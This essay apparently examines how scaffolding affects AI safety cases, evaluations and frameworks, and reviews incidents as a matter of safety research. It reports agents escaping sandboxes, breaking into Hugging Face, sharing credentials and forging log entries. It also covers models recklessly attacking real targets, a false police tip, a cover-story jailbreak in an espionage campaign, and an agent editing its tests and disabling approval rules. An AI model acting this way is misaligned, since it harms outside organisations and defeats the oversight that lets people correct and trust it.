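The next three claims are mainly trustworthiness arguments. Anthropic argues that misalignment it already knows about is unlikely to cause much harm, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is unlikely to cause much harm. The fifth and sixth claims concern whether safeguards and oversight would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately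 making a model misaligned is low.

Scaffolds matter most clearly for context-dependent misalignment, because new memory or tools put the model in situations that earlier tests did not include. One limitation Anthropic lists is that some forms of this misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The report also distinguishes between Anthropic's internal use of its models and external use by everyone else. For reversible threats from internal use, it calls catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment "likely to be mitigated". For external use, it considers such harm less likely, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. An appendix describes the internal protections, which include sandboxes, reviews of code changes, classifiers that can block actions and automated monitoring after the fact. Anthropic does not control its customers' scaffolds in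 the same way, which may explain the weaker wording.

Much of the argument is therefore about Anthropic's own systems and working practices as well as its models. A customer cannot simply adopt the conclusion, as is also true of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in another part of the report. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors. More thorough testing of the classifiers would not have revealed this, because they may have worked perfectly wherever they ran. A safeguard argument therefore needs evidence that the safeguard covers every route to the model, as well as evidence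 that it works.

Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February 2026. The September system card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Why a conclusion based on limited capability can expire

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment of this argument. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring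 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while the company was checking it.

If the conclusion rests mostly on the model's limited capability, it also depends on how much capability a better scaffold would add. To do serious harm covertly, a model would probably need to pursue a plan over many sessions, coordinate several copies of itself and gain access to important systems. Persistent memory, subagents and broader permissions can help with these, and developers can add them without training a new model.

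A simple calculation shows why the other parts of the argument matter too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe, a 1% chance that it is capable of doing so, and a 50% chance that nobody would stop it. If these chances are independent, the overall risk is

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.05%.

A scaffold that raises the chance of capability to 10% raises the overall risk to 0.5%. If better evidence had reduced the chance of an attempt to 1% and the chance of failing to stop it to 5%, the same scaffold would raise the overall risk to only 0.005%. These numbers are invented, but they show that strong evidence about alignment and oversight gives a developer some protection against being wrong about capability, which METR did not think Anthropic had.

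Some limits on capability will remain as scaffolding improves. A model that cannot judge whether a plan is sensible may still fail even with excellent memory and many subagents. METR's conclusion may therefore have stayed correct for months after its review. But to rely on that conclusion after adding a major new layer of scaffolding, Anthropic would need evidence that the capabilities METR considered had not changed much.

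METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was less reassuring about another part of the report. METR had much greater access to non-public data for this review. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models as of 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

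Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. In the September system card, Anthropic based its low rating partly on the judgement that the model remained well below its human researchers and engineers, and partly on measures of how fast the company's research was progressing. Comparing the model with a human researcher mainly measures the model, while the speed of a company's research also depends on its tools, how it divides the work and how quickly people can check the results. Better scaffolding could therefore speed up the company's research substantially while the model still looked much weaker than a good researcher.

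METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also started with agents in use, assessing misalignment risks from those that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The assessment covered four weeks, which suits systems whose scaffolds change often, but the findings can soon become outdated.

### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

An earlier METR report shows how a conclusion about a model can depend on the software and permissions around it. In November 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the models that might follow it over the next six months. It considered whether they could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and whether they could obtain the money and computers they need to run and avoid being shut down. METR judged both unlikely if existing trends continued.

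Part of its reasoning was that the new model involved "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". An affordance is something in a system's surroundings that lets it act, such as a tool, an account or access to a company's servers.

METR relied on OpenAI for much of the evidence about this. OpenAI said it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. It also said it had shared any internal tools or elicitation techniques known to drastically improve performance. METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

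OpenAI could make the first two statements false without changing the weights, by giving an agent a new job or a new password. The third could become outdated if someone found a much better scaffold. METR's conclusion depended on these conditions as well as its measurements.

METR's main measurement was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon. In METR's own scaffold, with up to 32 million tokens per attempt, this was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also tried the model in Codex and in a simple scaffold with compaction. It seemed to do worse in both, and its estimated time horizon in Codex was below one hour.

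This result is surprising because OpenAI had trained the model to work with compaction. METR suspected that Codex was designed for somewhat different kinds of work, and METR had spent much less time improving the compaction scaffold than its own. It also could not run all three scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. Still, the comparison suggests that testing a model in its developer's own scaffold can seriously underestimate what the model can do.

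METR then extrapolated past progress six months ahead. Its worst-case estimate for April 2026 was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, and it believed that even 20 hours would be too short for either danger. METR's scaffold and Codex differed by a factor of at least 2.7. A scaffold that improved on METR's by a factor of 2.7 would have raised the worst-case estimate to about 36 hours, outside the range METR had considered.

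This calculation does not show that METR was wrong. METR had already put a lot of work into its scaffold, so another gain of that size was much less likely, and its forecast was deliberately high. It also thought such changes were unlikely to affect its conclusions significantly. The model failed all five attempts at each of two longer projects, which METR estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. These failures support METR's conclusions, as does its finding that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on its tests.

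However, the tests could have missed a very large improvement. METR calculated that a composite agent matching the best result by any agent on every task would have a time horizon of about 10 hours, or about 15 hours 35 minutes after METR removed seven faulty tasks. To measure a scaffold that took agents far beyond this level, METR would have needed longer tasks, and it had few of those.

The table compares these four assessments. The third column gives the scaffold or the setting in which the model worked.

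| Document | Subject | Software around the model | Margin or period | What the conclusion covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for the 5.1 models | One model with two sets of safeguards | Differs by test, and includes claude.ai, Claude Code, browsers and teams of agents | A wider margin in the cyber safeguards because capability had risen | Mainly the model for dangerous capabilities, and particular products for some behaviour |
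| Anthropic, August 2026 risk report | Models up to 15 July 2026, including one it had not released | Internal sandboxes, classifiers, monitoring and code review, with external use considered separately | Dated to 15 July | Models together with the protections around them |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | One model and its likely successors | METR's own scaffold, with partial checks of two others | Six months of progress on past trends | OpenAI's agents, if there is no major break in the trend |
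| METR, pilot risk assessment | Agents used inside four AI companies | The companies' internal systems | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Agents in use during that period |

### OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators

Results like METR's depend on choices that readers may not notice. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to explain those choices and to match the scaffold to the claim they want to make. OpenAI says this matters because the scaffold can determine whether a capability appears in a test, especially in tasks with many steps.

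OpenAI recommends testing what a system can do with the strongest credible setup, meaning the tools, scaffold and budget that a capable user could reasonably have. For comparing systems, it recommends the same tasks, scoring and budget, with either one shared scaffold or a fixed set of standard ones. For testing safeguards, it recommends the strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker the evaluators are concerned about. These aims can conflict. A shared scaffold makes a comparison fair but may suit one model badly, so an evaluation that ranks systems well can still give a poor estimate of the highest risk.

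OpenAI says that the ideal test of maximum capability would use a custom scaffold for each task and system, but that this is currently impractical. It asks people who evaluate its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, which it calls a "common floor", because users are more likely to rely on Codex than on a stripped-down interface. METR's earlier result shows that this floor can be well below a model's limit, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much better in METR's scaffold than in Codex.

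OpenAI found that compaction improved GPT-5.5's performance on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent carries out a multi-step attack. Compaction had not seemed to help GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in METR's tests. Because the tasks and software were different, these results do not prove that the newer model is better at using compaction, but they do mean that evaluators should not drop a scaffold layer from their tests just because it failed to help an earlier model.

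The token budget can matter as much as the software. OpenAI cites cyber tests in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. In METR's tests, by contrast, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little beyond 5 million tokens. A budget that is sufficient for one set of tasks may therefore be too small for another.

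OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attack costs $50 to attempt and succeeds 2% of the time, each success costs $2,500 on average. Many attackers could afford that, even though a 2% success rate may look reassuring. The calculation applies only if the attacker can try repeatedly without being stopped and can tell when an attempt has succeeded.

Attackers can build scaffolds too. In tests of GPT-5.5, specialists at the UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a scaffold that inserted this pattern and preserved it from one turn to the next. Testers who tried only isolated prompts could have missed how well the attack worked and how easily someone could automate it.

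More powerful setups can also produce scores that are too high. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited faults in the tests. Evaluators therefore need to read samples of what the agent did, especially when a new scaffold has suddenly raised its score.

OpenAI wants evaluation reports to identify the model, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold, safeguards and budget. With that detail, a reader can tell whether a result covers a given product. The advice does not settle how to test for misalignment. OpenAI says that scaffolds for longer work may change which unintended behaviours evaluators need to look for, and that this needs more research.

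### Tests that a model may recognise

Evaluators also need to consider whether the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have been sure of this, and it may have behaved the same way regardless. But good behaviour in these tests is weaker evidence than it would be if the model had taken them for real work.

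Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, evaluators will see harm in about 0.04% of runs, or one in 2,500. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, the rate in use will be 0.95%, almost 24 times as high. These figures are invented to show the worst case, in which suspicion completely suppresses harmful behaviour. If the model were just as suspicious during real work, its suspicion would not make the tests unrepresentative.

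Comparing results across conditions is therefore more informative than reporting a single percentage. OpenAI's guidance describes such a comparison by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developers to remove knowledge from it or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so there was little sign of deliberate underperformance. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment evaluation in 52% of those runs, and in none of the runs in the comparison versions.

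METR had a similar concern about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It expected that such a model could recognise METR's tasks fairly easily, and it could not rule out deliberate underperformance, though it found no sign of this in 81 records that included the model's reasoning. METR also thought the model was too unreliable to mislead evaluators in a sophisticated way without leaving evidence, so this part of the argument depended on limited capability as well.

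The scaffold could give a model some of the clues that it is being tested. A test often begins with an empty memory, a few tidy files and an unusually clear opportunity to misbehave, whereas a real agent may inherit months of notes and a disorganised project. Testing the model in a copy of the product, with realistic files and history, would probably make the test harder to recognise, and it would tell the developer more about that product. But it would take more work, and the developer would have to protect any private information in the copied sessions.

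Monitoring real use avoids much of this problem, and it is how Anthropic discovered that Mythos 5.1 was launching subagents without permission checks. But the harm may already have happened by the time monitoring finds it, and monitoring can detect only what is visible to it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

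## Incidents involving scaffolded models

Between September 2025 and October 2026, scaffolded models were involved in several incidents that affected real organisations. The companies published enough detail about some of these incidents to examine what caused them. The possible causes are the model's disposition, a fault in the scaffold, a configuration error and the skill of a human attacker, and an incident can have more than one.

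### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described attacks by a group the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently. The attackers had told Claude they were a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests.

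Piscitello explains in *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign* that the attackers ran many instances of Claude Code and gave them different phases of the work, from surveying a target to analysing stolen data. Security firms legitimately do many of these things for clients who have agreed to them, so a safeguard that judges one request at a time has little basis for telling an attack from authorised work. The attackers needed only a cover story to get one capable model to do nearly everything, whereas Jones and colleagues, in their experiment, had to give the plainly harmful parts to a weaker model.

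The attackers' skill mattered, because they invented the cover story and organised the work. The 80% to 90% figure does not show how much it mattered, since a few human decisions could be a tenth of the work and still determine whether an attack succeeded. Anthropic detected and stopped the campaign, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

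In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with no human attacker involved. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. Fortune (2026) described a separate 23-page Hugging Face report, to which OpenAI contributed.

The test, called ExploitGym, ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access. Agents could get software packages through an internal service that many test runs shared. They found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to reach the internet, where they looked for solutions to their tasks. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold some, and got into its systems between 11 and 13 July, starting with login details that users had accidentally exposed. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code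 repositories. Most of this activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The shared service had also begun to carry information between runs. In May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking others to upload it. Later agents found such notes and added their own, and by July agents in separate test runs were exchanging login details and methods. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Any safety argument that treated each run as one isolated agent was therefore wrong, even though no engineer had added persistent memory or a way for these agents to work together.

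OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) that no model has ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join in when they had more tokens to reason with. Evaluators raise token budgets to find the limits of a model's ability, but larger budgets also made this test more dangerous.

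Oversight failed here because staff saw some of this activity but did not recognise how serious it was. A team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

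The model's disposition was also part of the cause. OpenAI found that one of the research model's training runs had sometimes rewarded it for probing systems outside its task, and that the probing became more common as training went on.

An experiment after the incident suggests that the scaffold also had a very large effect. OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that a production scaffold and system prompt could cut the rate more than 100-fold compared with the lighter prompts it uses for research models. If this holds up, much of the good behaviour in OpenAI's products comes from the software around the model, and a customer who builds a different scaffold would have to supply something comparable.

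OpenAI calls the result preliminary and gives no counts. The experiment changed both the scaffold and the prompt, and the report identifies the scaffold as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its test environment.

### Cybersecurity exercises that reached real targets

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's incidents began when a misunderstanding with a testing partner left an evaluation environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access. In one exercise, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

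In July, Anthropic said these cases were closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it could see was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a September alignment assessment, after its researchers restarted the models from points in the original records and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

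Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It then built a simulation of the faulty exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Since the environment was the same, the difference must come from the models. But Anthropic believes none of this would have happened without the configuration error that left the environment connected to the internet.

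The exercises ran without the cyber safeguards that protect released models. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated, so an oversight argument based on that monitor would have failed even with a complete record.

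A test by the UK's AI Security Institute rules out accidental internet access as the explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise, again without cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate for this exercise could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

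### Restricted data and a false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents and says they had minimal impact.

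Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

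The tip, dated 18 July, never reached detectives because a filter marked it as spam, Police1 reported in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The gap in the instructions explains well why the model submitted a form, but not why it invented a sighting. A model without a scaffold could have written the same sentences without affecting anyone. They became a false report only because the scaffold could send them, and the scaffold relied on written instructions when software could have blocked all submissions.

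Earlier tests of Haiku 4.5 as an agent had not predicted this. Its October 2025 system card covered safety in "agentic" roles, and The Jerusalem Post reports that the model got a perfect score on Anthropic's test of agentic misalignment. That test checks for misconduct such as blackmail in a simulated company, so a perfect score is weak evidence about whether a model will fill in a real form carelessly.

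In the cases involving fees, access tokens and the fetching tool, Claude worked around an existing restriction, so missing instructions cannot explain what it did. These cases are therefore stronger evidence about the model's disposition.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company had already added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. Cutting off the internet protects outsiders without changing the model. But customers use Claude with the live web, so results from the closed environment will be less representative of the products.

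### Tests that might have revealed the problems

A bare model cannot reach a network, submit a form or read another agent's notes, so testing one could at most have revealed related tendencies, such as believing a cover story or inventing details. The table suggests what a more useful test would have included. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it has since added a version of the third test to them.

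| Incident | Scaffold layers involved | Premise that failed | A more useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Tools and many coding agents | Filters can recognise a harmful task from the requests they see | A complete attack with a cover story, split among agents |
| Hugging Face | Sandbox, shared package service, unplanned memory, large token budgets | Runs are isolated, and staff will stop a dangerous one | Many agents working for a long time near a shared service, with some impossible tasks |
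| Misconfigured exercises | Network access and a prompt that described it wrongly | The model will stop when a target may be real | An exercise with mixed signs of reality and no permitted solution |
| Police tip | Browsing tool, written rules and late monitoring | The rules cover harmful actions, and someone will notice a breach in time | Open-ended browsing on copies of real sites with working forms |

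In Anthropic's simulation, changing the model cut severe harm from about 80% of runs to about 30%, and in OpenAI's, changing the scaffold and prompt cut out-of-scope attacks more than 100-fold. The two results are not comparable because the models, tasks and definitions of harm differed. But together they are good evidence against any explanation based only on the model or only on the scaffold.

### What incident reports cannot show

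Incident reports seldom include the number of similar runs that went well, so they can't be used to work out how common such failures are. Even when a total is known, the resulting rate can mislead. After its first disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records and found no cases as severe as the seven runs behind its four incidents. Dividing seven by that total gives about one in 69 million, but most of those records did not come from cyber exercises with open internet access. The UK institute's exercise gives a rate of about one in five, but for a single hacking task without cyber safeguards, so neither rate is an estimate for ordinary use.

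Reports also cover only the incidents someone has found. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four incidents, which was found while staff were collecting material for METR. OpenAI linked its agents to the July break-in partly by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, which had already detected and disclosed it. AI labs can search detailed records of their own tests, while a small company using an agent may keep few records or none. The number of incidents labs publish is therefore poor evidence that their systems are less safe than their customers'.

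The company involved often writes the main account of an incident and chooses what to leave out. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request, and gave less detail for the same reason. Claims that a product's safeguards would have prevented an incident are especially hard for outsiders to check. Independent reviews can help. METR has an agreement with Anthropic that gives it access to confidential records and staff. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also examined the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident.

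Explanations can change after other people have recorded them. On 1 September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributed Anthropic's first three incidents to misconfigured test environments. Eight days later, Anthropic put much more of the blame on its models. A researcher counting the causes of AI incidents from such entries would have recorded a configuration error and missed the models' recklessness.

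## Rules and methods for updating a safety case

Safety engineers had to deal with changing systems long before AI. One well-known failure involved the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft that its manufacturers had modified over decades.

### The Nimrod aircraft

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). An extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* traces the design flaws to three stages. The manufacturer fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, added a cooling system that used the same hot air in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. The inquiry concluded that the hot pipework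 had ignited fuel. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the inquiry thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, though a leaking coupling was also possible.

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to prepare and cost more than £400,000. In a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said it had left 40% of the risks without proper controls, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that the safety case existed. In November 2004, while it was still being prepared, a duct had burst on another Nimrod. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to a passage from the inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

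Scaffolds can create similar hazards by combining tools. A data leak may need one tool that reads private records and another that sends messages, just as the fire needed both hot pipes and escaping fuel. A long record of safe use is also weak evidence once the system has changed.

However, the Nimrod's safety case did not go out of date. Work on it began more than ten years after the last of the three modifications, so the hazard was already there to find. A rule requiring an update after every change would have done little good if the people applying it had assumed the aircraft was safe.

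The Nimrod's major modifications were also about a decade apart, and engineers could inspect its pipes. OpenAI can change Codex's prompts from its own servers at any time, and nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights. But an AI developer can copy a whole system, test it thousands of times and quickly restore an earlier version, which no aircraft engineer can do.

### What triggers a new assessment

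Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework for managing severe risks, and the EU has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Only OpenAI's framework and the EU code clearly allow a new tool or memory feature to trigger a reassessment even if the model stays the same.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. Neither rule mentions scaffolding, but Anthropic promises to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" in its protective measures, generally in the next Risk Report.

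A Risk Report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic added a memory feature the day after that date, the public might wait about seven months for a Risk Report that covered it. Anthropic could publish something sooner, but these rules would not require it to.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires an assessment before the first release of a new frontier model. A later version of the model needs another assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Google checks for such changes after further training, so a new scaffold would not prompt a check. Instead, Google tries to anticipate scaffolds by testing the model with the kinds of tools and software people are likely to use with it. It also leaves a safety buffer, and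 may test more often if progress makes the buffer too small. Google may also revise a safety case after release because of what its monitoring finds.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is broader. It covers agentic systems that substantially extend the frontier of capability, including agents used only inside the company. It also covers "significant new features" for an existing model if they make the earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". An internal safety group decides unclear cases. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" because scaffolds keep improving. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version.

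Companies that sign the EU's July 2025 code agree to update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that the justification for accepting its risks no longer holds. The code's examples include a material change in what the model can do or reach, such as when it gets access to more tools, and a material change in how AI systems use the model. If the company plans such a change itself, it has to finish the update before release. However, a model's developer may not know what tools its customers have added.

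Words such as "significant" and "material" leave room for many small changes to add up. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 30% of the time, and the danger threshold is 50%. Ten scaffold changes that each add 2 percentage points would bring it to 50%, though none might look significant. A developer can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it fully assessed instead of the previous release. Google DeepMind makes this kind of comparison for new model versions, and a developer could do the same for scaffolds.

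### Recording which configuration ran

To make that comparison, the developer has to know exactly what it assessed and what is running now. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a standard record for this. It divides the scaffold into eight components: planning, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, the sandbox, permissions, checks and logs, and the runtime, which handles things like retries and time limits.

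Gertler and colleagues list sandboxing and permissions separately because one can fail while the other works. An agent inside a working sandbox can still delete the project it is working on if its permissions are too loose. An agent that has escaped its sandbox may not be bound by approval rules. A report that mentions only a "security layer" would not show which of these failures was possible.

When a developer releases a product, it records the components, the model, and what users or the agent may change. Each run adds three records: the starting configuration, any material changes during the run, and the final configuration and outcome. The entry for each change includes the old and new values, who asked for it, who authorised it, and whether anyone reversed it. Gertler and colleagues filled in an example from Claude Code's documentation and found that it produced none of the three run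 records in this form, though its logs would allow a partial reconstruction.

The run records matter because an agent may change its own scaffold. In one of their examples, an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval rule for that tool. A reviewer who saw only one of these steps might not realise how much control had been lost.

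An agent that can turn off an approval rule might also be able to keep that change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, which found that agents had shared ways to make a recorded command differ from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained such false entries, all of them small in scale. Gertler and colleagues therefore want software outside the agent's reach to write the record, and someone to compare it with independent observations of the system.

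The proposal is new, and its evidence comes mostly from coding agents. It also counts any change to the configuration of the eight components as material, so a revised style guide gets an entry just as a disabled sandbox does. Someone still has to work out which safety claims each change affects.

### Connecting changes to claims

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a partly automatic way to make this connection in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They adapted it from work on self-driving cars, whose software also changes after release. The developer writes the safety case in a form that software can check and attaches measurable indicators to its claims. When an indicator passes a set limit, the software flags the claim for people to review.

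For example, a developer might claim that a monitor sees every command an agent runs. The indicator could be the number of commands in the monitor's log as a percentage of the number the sandbox counts. If a new release passed a fifth of the commands to subagents that the monitor doesn't record, the indicator would fall from 100% to 80%, and the software could flag the claim the same day.

Indicators work best for events that happen often. Suppose a product runs 10,000 sessions a day and an agent ignores an instruction in one session in 10,000. If an update doubles that rate, the developer should see about 60 cases in a month instead of 30, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. But if a catastrophe has a one in ten million chance per session, one would occur about every 1,000 days on average. The indicators therefore have to track earlier warning signs, such as ignored instructions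 or gaps in the log.

People also have to act on warnings. Nimrod aircraft leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, but according to Haddon-Cave the leaks had come to seem normal. Setting both the limit and the response in advance makes it harder for people to get used to a warning.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, raise a more basic objection to how AI researchers use safety cases. They argue that work on frontier AI mostly concerns the decision to release a model, and treats the model as safe because its developer tested it and found no problem. In older industries, a safety case covers a system from early design until it goes out of use. Aircraft, for example, are considered safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

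This criticism is fair for any safety case that ends with the decision to release, but less so for work that already plans for updates, such as the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the sketch briefly discusses the later stages. Many of their own examples concern how developers train models, but the criticism applies equally to scaffolds, which often change after release.

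They also criticise the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues for supporting one claim directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. Such an argument matters when the scaffold changes. If a safety case explains that a test supports a claim because the test agent had the same tools as the product, anyone adding a tool can see that the explanation no longer holds, which they could not see from a test score alone.

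A more complete safety case could also become too long to use. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to replace safety cases with short "risk cases", which they would write themselves with help from the people who operate and maintain the equipment. The Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases, as Feakins and colleagues point out, but the advice about length and authorship is still useful. The engineers who maintain a scaffold are likely to know about changes that an outside consultant would miss.

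### Limits outside the model

Some claims survive most changes because they do not depend on the model's behaviour. One example is credential isolation in Anthropic's Managed Agents. In the service's original design, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as access tokens, which work like passwords. An attacker who hijacked the agent through a malicious document only had to get it to read the tokens in its container. The attacker could then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

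Anthropic kept the tokens out of the sandbox instead of limiting what each token allowed. Anthropic points out that limiting them assumes something about what Claude cannot do with a limited token, and the assumption may fail as models improve. For code repositories, the system uses the token while it sets up the sandbox, so Claude can later send and fetch code without handling the token. Tokens for outside services stay in a separate vault. When Claude requests a tool, an intermediary program takes the right token from the vault, calls the service and returns only the result.

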